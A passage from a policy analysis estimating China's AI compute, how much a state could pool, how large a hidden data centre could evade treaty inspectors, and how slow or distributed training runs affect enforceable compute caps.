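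ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres (interval 600,000 to 1.8 million). The largest uncertainty concerns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ChinaTalk added up known projects, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, but none would say. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculates that even a modest share of American cloud compute could increase China's AI compute by more than 60%.

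Rentals may have grown well beyond this since then. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the American rules of November 2026 on remote use might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Epoch assumes that an Nvidia B300 GPU costs roughly $40,000, so this revenue would equal the price of more than a million GPUs, although some of it would come from networking equipment.

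ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use the rented machines for large-scale training, because signals take too long to travel. That delay would seriously hinder training across two clusters, one in Malaysia and one in China, but not training done entirely within the Malaysian cluster, where the chips would exchange results locally and the developer would send only data and instructions. A White House adviser has said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

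Rented compute should be counted separately because the provider can see the customer's activity and cut off access. SemiAnalysis regards this as a reason to let Chinese developers rent from trusted providers instead of banning such rentals. The provider can intervene only until training ends, because the customer can then copy the finished model home.

### The national total

The estimates for the end of 2025 add up as follows.

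| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips (ChinaTalk) | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| **Total inside China** | **2.0 million** | – |
| Rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Adding the low ends of the three estimates gives 1.2 million H100-equivalents inside China, and adding the high ends gives 3.3 million. The true total is unlikely to be near either extreme, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. With ChinaTalk's own smuggling estimate, the total would be 1.8 million. In Epoch's ownership data, Chinese companies own 1.12 million, apparently without smuggled chips, and adding the smuggling estimate also gives about 1.8 million. The calculations below use 1.9 million,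 or about 9% of the world's compute at the time.

ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on the compute that Chinese companies needed to train and run their models, gives weak support to its count of chips. It found that the companies needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of the whole fleet was in use at a time, which gives a total of 2.8 million including rentals. This matches the count of chips almost exactly, but only because of the 20% assumption. If 40% were in use, the total would be 1.4 million.

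The other figure comes from a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article. The comment cites a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if 8-bit.

Huawei's 2026 production adds 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the Institute for Progress's assumption about smuggling would add another 280,000 to 700,000. Together they raise the total to between 3.1 million and 3.5 million by late 2026, or roughly 4 million with the H200s in Hong Kong. China's share of the world's compute would still have fallen to between 6% and 8%, because the world total grew faster.

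### How much could be pooled

The national total is an upper limit on what one project could use. The table applies the earlier assumptions, 90 days at 40% utilisation, to different shares of that total. The last column uses 3.5 million as a round figure for late 2026.

| Share pooled | Smuggled chips only (660,000) | All chips in China, end of 2025 (1.9 million) | Late 2026 (3.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
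| 100% | 2.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 25% | 5.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 10% | 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 2% | 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Pooling 10% of the chips in China at the end of 2025 would have supported a training run slightly larger than Grok 4's. By late 2026, 10% would have exceeded the highest cap in any of the proposed treaties.

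Pooling is harder than this arithmetic implies for several reasons, most obviously because ownership is divided. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) points out that dozens of Chinese developers share the supply and use much of it to run models. Many smuggled chips also appear to have gone to small buyers. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

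But some owners already hold a lot of compute. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents. If they all went to one buyer, they would be nearly enough for a 90-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The 10,000 H200s that individual internet companies obtained would be enough for a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the same time, which is three times the EU threshold.

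Mixed hardware is a harder problem to solve. In a single training run, fast chips sit idle until slow ones finish unless engineers divide the work to suit each type. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips also need different software. A state could avoid much of these problems by training on one type of chip at a time. By ChinaTalk's count, China had about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs at the end of 2025, equivalent to half a million H100s. China's H800s alone could complete 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. A second type of chip could separately generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning.

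At least until recently, the evidence on software favoured those who doubt Huawei's chips. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman report that, as of July 2025, all of Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips. According to Expansión, developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips by 2025.

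Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips are beginning to power training runs. Huawei plans to ship systems in late 2026 with up to 8,192 linked chips each. Counting each chip as half an H100, eight full-size systems would have enough computing power for a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. However, Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well chips at opposite ends of a system communicate.

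If poor software limited the Chinese-made chips to 20% utilisation while the others reached 40%, the 1.9 million would still complete about 4.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, roughly a quarter less than in the table.

Defects and repairs are harder to quantify. Blablová and Rahman describe Chinese chips as prone to defects. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. A state with far more chips than a training run needed could at least replace faulty ones with spares.

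Distance also limits how much compute a state can pool. Introl, a data-centre contractor, says in its blog post *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* that China is developing a national computing network to join public and private cloud services. Such a network could send separate jobs to whichever site has room, but that doesn't make distant sites work as one training cluster. For a very large training run, a state would probably have to move chips to one site or a few neighbouring ones.

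Even without pooling, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, could use its estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents to complete 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, or half that at 20%. The site holds 2% to 4% of the national total, depending on the year. Reaching 10% would require a cluster two to four times as large, which would be demanding but within reach of a state that has made AI a priority.

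If ChinaTalk is right that only about a fifth of China's fleet is in use at a time, the state could pool a tenth of the chips by taking mostly idle ones, which might not disrupt other users much. Pooling half would be far more disruptive, because the government would have to shut down services that companies and the public rely on, and developers would lose the machines they need for experiments. A plan to deny China large training runs can therefore reasonably assume that the state could pool at least 10% of the fleet, and the safest assumption for a short national emergency is considerably higher.

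## How large a hidden data centre could go undetected

Inspectors could know that a country has about 3.5 million H100-equivalents without knowing where they are. A state with that many could join an agreement to put all AI chips under monitoring, declare 3.4 million, and keep the other 100,000 in a building it never reported. The agreement would constrain that state only if somebody could find the building.

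The size of the smallest hidden site that inspectors can reliably detect limits how strict a verifiable coverage target can be. If inspectors can reliably find only sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, nobody could confirm that a state had met a target of no undeclared sites above 1,000.

### Why the search for existing chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. Inspectors must therefore stop owners from misusing monitored chips, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find undeclared existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how well inspectors could still do each task as the compute needed for a violation falls.

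They expect misuse of monitored chips to remain preventable. Inspectors would have access to the building, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic, and could rerun samples of the declared work to check the results. If doubts remained, they could cut power to the whole site. A lower compute threshold would raise the cost of monitoring, because more owners could commit a violation, but inspectors would still watch every chip.

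New chips are also fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and TSMC and three memory manufacturers dominate other stages of production. Officials could track each chip from the factory to its data centre and, as a last resort, halt production. Stealing enough chips in transit would become easier as the number needed fell. Secret factories might eventually become practical, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain larger and easier to find than the data centres they would supply.

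These judgements concern only technical feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out commercial and legal obstacles, and they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Undeclared chips are harder to account for than declared ones because inspectors don't know whether they exist. Smaller sites give off weaker signals and are easier to mistake for ordinary buildings, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first as the threshold falls. If officials tracked all new chips, however, inspectors would need to search for undeclared ones only when the agreement began, because nobody could add to the hidden stock afterwards.

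### What gives a data centre away

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so large data centres need a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite images, along with backup generators and electrical substations. The biggest sites also need large transmission lines. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power.

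Cooling is less distinctive at smaller sites because cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, even though its building might cover only 2,000 square metres. A row of towers beside a building that small is suspicious, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

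The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of three sizes of facility, along with the training run each could complete in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres at least this large, worldwide | 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
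| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 1,325–30,000 | 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought their figure for sites above 10 megawatts was probably too low because it missed many Chinese and company-owned facilities.

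Electricity records could provide another list of candidates, since data centres draw a large, steady load day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines. A data centre drawing 100 kilowatts would have a load similar to those of millions of American businesses.

Inspectors also cannot easily tell from outside what a data centre is for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Infrared images may show that a data centre is in use, because constant cooling can keep its temperature within a narrow range all day. Inspectors would probably still have to visit to learn what it was computing. They could visit every data centre above 10 megawatts with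 a lot of work, but visiting every building that might contain 100 H100-equivalents would be impractical.

### The evidence for the ten-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The direct evidence is a test of a program that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to recognise data centres. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

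Four misses are very little evidence about small sites. A program that could recognise half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could lie anywhere in that range (roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. It shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but can't establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than public researchers.

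Searching a whole country is harder than recognising the large sites in a sample, because the program must also reject ordinary buildings. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred of them, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads for every million scanned. Public information would not always narrow the search. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI warning that some data centres will not appear in any news reports, rumours or databases.

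More efficient chips also increase the amount of computing power that could go undetected, because satellites can show cooling equipment but not how much computing the chips do. At the power figures used earlier, 10 megawatts of computing equipment could run about 6,900 H100s, or enough Blackwell GPUs to match 12,000 H100s. A regulator should therefore state the detection limit in megawatts and recalculate the H100-equivalents with each new generation of chips.

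### When a state tries to hide a site

Concealment makes all these figures less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They consider the question under-investigated, so the range is a judgement, not a measurement.

Researchers can probably trace all but about a million of the world's chips to an owner, which suggests a rough upper bound of a million chips for the largest hidden cluster. This bound holds only if known owners hide none of their chips. A state could take chips from a well-known company, and the ownership data would still list them under the company's name.

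Some methods also depend on the suspected state's cooperation. Satellite imaging requires no permission, but a government can close its airspace to drones and aircraft or refuse to release electricity records. Vibration or noise sensors may help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they are of little use for searching a large territory.

### Combining several methods

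Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, they propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
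- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each complete layer would address both declared and hidden clusters, and satellite images would supplement all six layers. The proposal covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so its lower limit is close to the size where Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to weaken.

Data-intercepting devices and power sensors can monitor a cluster only if someone has installed them there. To find undeclared clusters, inspectors would have to rely more on people and on accounting for every chip, for example by checking that registered chips have not moved to an unreported building.

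Chip accounting would have to be extremely accurate, because in a country with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, an error of 0.3% could conceal 10,000 of them. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors and having international inspectors check samples of them. But these records may identify only the first buyer, and the smuggling cases described earlier show that chips can end up with someone else.

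Whistleblowing, like satellite detection, is less reliable for smaller sites, because fewer people know about them. If each person who knows about a hidden data centre has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people but 18% with 20. The 1% figure is an assumption for illustration. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes comparatively simple to set up but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

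Suppose inspectors use four methods: sales records, satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence. Each has a 40% chance of revealing a hidden site, independently of the others. The chance that all four fail is 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or about 13%, so inspectors would find about 87% of hidden sites.

In practice the methods may share a weakness. A secret military programme might employ only a few carefully chosen people and leave no commercial records, which would defeat several methods at once. Suppose that 30% of hidden sites are like this, and that each method has a 5% chance of detecting one of them and a 55% chance of detecting any other hidden site. Each method still has a 40% chance of detecting a site on average, but together the methods detect noticeably fewer sites than they would if they failed independently.

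| Number of methods | Sites found if the methods are independent | Sites found if they share this weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 59% |
| 4 | 87% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 80% |

In the last column, going from four methods to eight raises the chance of detection by only seven percentage points, because four methods already find nearly all the easier sites. Even the figures in this column are too high if the state can choose what kind of site to build. It would presumably choose the well-protected kind, which all four methods together would find only 19% of the time.

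Baker and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a whole verification regime. A state that wants to cheat will look for the violation least likely to be discovered, so the regime is roughly as effective as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but find only 60% of hidden sites, a well-informed state would build a hidden site and face a 60% chance of discovery. Better monitoring of declared chips would not change that chance. It might still deter a state that expected severe penalties, if discovery came before the training run was finished.

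Much of this system doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states can get around the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. They are confident because they found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but that is weaker evidence than a field test against an opponent who is trying to cheat.

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similarly hopeful conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*, despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that states will insist on secrecy even for uses of AI that a treaty covers. They still think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, though not today. One version of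 their plan would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. States would also build a jointly verified data centre to check confidential information without revealing it.

This hardware would mainly help inspectors learn what known data centres compute. Harack and colleagues think satellites and intelligence can reveal the broad outline of a state's investments in chips and power but are of limited use for learning what its computers are doing. If training works well across many small data centres, a regime must cover small sites, which are the hardest to find. The verification hardware would help only after inspectors had found them, so the regime would still depend heavily on records of where chips went.

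### The training run that fits below the limit

A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, about thirty times the strictest proposed treaty cap. With 8-bit arithmetic and 60% utilisation, the same site could reach about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just short of the American reporting threshold. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days even without 8-bit arithmetic or higher utilisation. That is more than half the estimated compute used to train Grok 4.

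Searching for large buildings is a reasonable way to enforce a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but it is nearly useless for a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>, which a site with 325 H100s could exceed in just over 90 days. To enforce the lower cap, inspectors would need almost complete records of who received the chips, or informants who knew about the site.

AI Futures Project made a more optimistic estimate alongside *AI 2040*, its July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China jointly monitor AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the team estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly through customer records. The remaining 1.5% would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents out of a world stock of 50 million, or 52,500 out of China's 3.5 million. If a state gathered those 52,500 into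 one cluster, it could complete 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days.

The team accepts this risk because it calculates that a covert project with so little compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the team's modelling of covert projects as a best guess with substantial uncertainty, and says that team members had different intuitions about it. Even if inspectors did find 98.5% of the chips, the agreement would be safe only while dangerous AI required much more compute than the remaining 1.5% could provide.

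## How far a longer run can make up for fewer chips

A state that can keep a data centre secret does not need to stop training after 90 days. Half as many chips can do the same work in twice the time. The table shows how many H100s each run needs at 40% utilisation, with the power for the computing equipment in brackets.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
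| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,250 (5 MW) | 800 (1.2 MW) | 400 (0.6 MW) |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,500 (47 MW) | 8,000 (12 MW) | 4,000 (6 MW) |

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP spread over two years fits in a site below 10 megawatts, where satellite detection becomes unreliable. Extra time also lets known sites complete larger runs. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, could reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the highest cap in any of the proposed treaties, in a year.

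Adding chips eventually stops shortening a run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that runs above about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP can't finish efficiently within three months on present technology, because moving data takes too much of the time. This limit is forty times the size of Grok 4's run, so it doesn't affect any of the thresholds discussed here.

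### The longest sensible run

Developers could save a lot of money on chips by training for years, but leading runs usually last two to four months. One reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and a larger budget, and may overtake one who started early.

Suppose a developer owns 4,000 H100s and wants to train a model that would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with today's algorithms. A run started now would take 24 months. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds every year, a run started nine months from now would take only ten and a half months, and the model would be ready more than four months sooner.

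Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a general rule. A developer has to finish by a deadline D and chooses a starting date S. Whatever the developer can buy and knows at the start determines how much useful work the cluster does each day. If that amount grows at a combined rate g, the total by the deadline is proportional to

e<sup>gS</sup> × (D − S).

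A later start increases the first factor and reduces the second. The total is greatest where its derivative with respect to S, e<sup>gS</sup> × [g(D − S) − 1], equals zero. This happens when D − S = 1/g, so the longest sensible run is

**T = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of algorithms + growth rate of spending)**

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so threefold growth counts as 1.10. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. The rate for spending is less certain. Epoch AI reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which suggests about 3.5, although these figures cover everything the companies do. With these rates,

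T = 1 ÷ (0.30 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.38 years, or four and a half months.

Epoch AI also has a lower estimate of 2.4-fold annual growth in spending on large training runs, which would make T a little over five months.

Growing budgets may matter less than this calculation implies, because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. When it leaves out spending growth, Epoch AI estimates the longest sensible run at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added an intermediate case in which the developer keeps adding new chips but can't change the algorithm after starting. At current rates, their equation gives a longest sensible run of just over six months.

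The rule doesn't describe how developers choose the length of a run. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests it on 95 past runs. The longest took six months, which is consistent with most versions of the limit. But the average run used a GPU that was two and a half years old, and new chips appear only every one to two years, so delaying a run by a few months often brings no better hardware. Sevilla replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the disadvantage of releasing late. He still expects a limit of about a year to hold, at least while hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

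A government could exceed the limit if it accepted the waste. At current rates, and allowing for better algorithms, a two-year run would achieve only 7% as much as a run of the best length finishing on the same day. Sevilla and colleagues note that the rule doesn't apply to most developers who rent chips. Those developers have good reason to wait and then rent many chips briefly, so very slow runs are mainly an option for actors who own their chips.

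### Slower progress makes slow runs worthwhile

A strict agreement that limited chip production and large experiments would probably slow progress in hardware and algorithms, as well as growth in spending. The first two rows of the table use current rates of progress, with and without growth in spending. The last two assume slower progress, for illustration.

| Hardware per dollar, yearly | Algorithms, yearly | Spending, yearly | Longest sensible run | What a two-year run achieves, compared with the best length |
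|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months | 7% |
| 1.35× | 3× | no growth | 8.6 months | 46% |
| 1.2× | 1.5× | no growth | 20 months | 99% |
| 1.1× | 1.2× | no growth | 3.6 years | 87% |

In the last row, two years is too short. An actor who trained for the full 3.6 years could complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with about 2,200 H100s, compared with 21,000 for a run of four and a half months. An agreement that slowed AI this much would therefore have to prevent clusters about a tenth as large as before.

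Progress elsewhere also matters only if the actor can use it. If officials track every new chip, the owner of a hidden cluster can't upgrade, and only better algorithms are worth waiting for. The longest sensible run is then 11 months if algorithms improve threefold a year, but five and a half years if they improve only 1.2-fold. In the slower case, the owner of the 4,000 H100s gains nothing by delaying the two-year run.

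Some proposals rely on slow developers falling behind. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes a developer will accept a run of at most about 18 months. If controls force a malicious actor to take three years or more, the paper calls the result "effectively safe", because leading models will have improved by then and governments will have had time to react. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, that standard would mean keeping the actor below about 2,700 H100s.

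This reasoning is fairly convincing while AI progresses quickly. During a pause, however, the leading models would hardly improve, so a secret run could produce the world's most capable model even if it took three years. An actor might choose a longer run for this reason. A late model can also still be harmful when better ones exist, although the delay gives others time to prepare defences.

### Practical limits on a slow run

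Running fewer chips for longer should not make hardware failures a bigger problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, estimates the average time between failures in a cluster by dividing the average for one chip by the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year, a deliberately harsh assumption, a cluster of 32,500 has a failure every 16 minutes and a cluster of 4,000 has one about every two hours. Either would have about 8,000 failures while completing 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Bigger clusters lose more time to each failure because a single fault can hold up more chips. In the team's simulations, a conventional cluster that could continue without its failed parts spent 88% of its time on useful work with 150,000 chips and 58% with 1.2 million.

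An owner with no legal supply of chips would find it harder to replace broken ones. The breakdown rates of large clusters imply that at most 17.5% of chips would fail permanently each year. At that rate, the cluster would average 83% of its original size over two years, and the owner could make up for the loss by starting with about a fifth more chips. A run that failed completely after 18 months would be a much bigger setback.

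A longer run also doesn't increase a cluster's memory. Together, the chips must hold the model's parameters and several other values that training stores for each parameter. A single site with 400 H100s has 32 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B occupy about 0.8 terabytes in 16-bit form, so memory would not prevent a two-year run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP there. Memory becomes a constraint at much smaller sites.

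The longer a run lasts, the more chances others have to discover it. Suppose inspectors, informants or intelligence services have a 3% chance each month of finding a given site. The chance of discovery before the run ends is 9% for three months, 31% for a year and 52% for two years. Routine inspections also work better against longer runs. If inspectors visit a site on one random day a year, they have about a one-in-four chance of arriving during a 90-day run, but they will always catch a run that lasts a full year.

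These figures assume that a small site is as easy to find as a large one. If the monthly chance of discovery were proportional to the number of chips, a slow run would be no riskier overall than a fast one. If sites below some size are much harder to detect, as seems to be the case with satellite images, a slow run on a small site would be safer for the evader. A longer run therefore helps inspectors mainly where they have methods that work at small sites, such as informants and chip records.

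### Training across several sites

An actor without one large cluster might try to link several smaller ones. In ordinary training, each chip processes part of a batch of data, and the chips combine their results before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips do this several times a second. Connections between sites are slower and signals have farther to travel, so chips split across sites spend more time waiting.

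According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of roughly 235,000 updates would take eight days.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large cloud companies that link their own data centres and communities that pool hardware over the internet. The companies can avoid most of the delay in sending data between sites by laying dedicated fibre-optic cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt network of 23 American sites connected by 4,800 kilometres of cable. The sites would process a batch in about five seconds and exchange the results in less than a quarter of a second, so training would take at most 5% longer than at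 a single site. Linking the sites would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Companies have already tried smaller networks of linked data centres. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single sites where they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and complicate the engineering. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for this kind of network. A state that built one could pool chips in distant data centres without moving them, which strengthens the case for counting an owner's chips across all sites.

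Without dedicated cables, the sites have to communicate less often. In Google's DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before they combine their changes. The copies drift apart in the meantime, so the combined model learns less from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI reports that training on eight sites instead of one has the same effect on the model as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. By a simple extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster.

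Newer methods may lose less quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares a conventional run with one split across eight loosely connected groups of chips. Both runs trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The conventional run averaged 70.1 on text tests, and the split run averaged 69.8. But each run used only about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the result may not hold at the frontier or with many more groups. Google DeepMind (2026) has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *SPICE* (2026) presents another method that limits, but doesn't eliminate, the loss of quality as the number of copies of the model grows.

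Public projects that train over the internet are far smaller than frontier runs. The table estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. Its last column gives the share of time the chips spend computing instead of communicating, which is not the same as utilisation.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
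| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1/8,000 | 82% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1/1,700 | – |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1/1,000 | 94.5% |

The figures for model size, tokens and computing time come from *Covenant-72B* by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), who describe their run as the largest of its kind. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on almost twice as many tokens in a conventional cluster. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training methods make the comparison imperfect.

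The compute used to train models over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that internet training projects can gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days at its peak computing power.

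A project that trains a model over the internet could cross a fixed compute threshold long before it caught up with the frontier. If the compute used in the largest such run grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, it would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about a year and 10<sup>26</sup> in less than two. That growth may well slow as projects need more participants, but a treaty with a low cap could not safely ignore these projects.

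### Countermeasures

MIRI's proposed agreement would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips were slow.

The agreement would also rely on tracing existing chips and on whistleblowers, neither of which requires finding a large building. The United States and China could demand inspections of suspicious sites, and evidence of network connections there might lead inspectors to other sites. MIRI concludes that these measures together make it highly unlikely that an illicit network could remain secret, though it had not yet published the full study behind this judgement.

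For rented chips, Seferis and Fist, like ChinaTalk, favour having cloud providers check their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body. To catch slow runs, that body would have to add up each customer's use across providers and over several years. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training, but many more could rent out 4,000 H100s for two years, so much smaller providers would also have to report.

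## Ways to dangerous capability that need less training compute

An actor could also reach a dangerous capability with fewer operations, whereas a slow run or a network of small sites still has to perform the full number. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year, and an actor who can learn from an existing model, or download it, may skip most of the training. How long a coverage target stays useful therefore depends on how fast compute requirements fall.

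### Rival estimates of efficiency gains

The best-known estimate is that the requirement falls about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and co-authors published it in 2024, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a formula that predicts how badly a language model guesses the next token:

**error = E + A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>**

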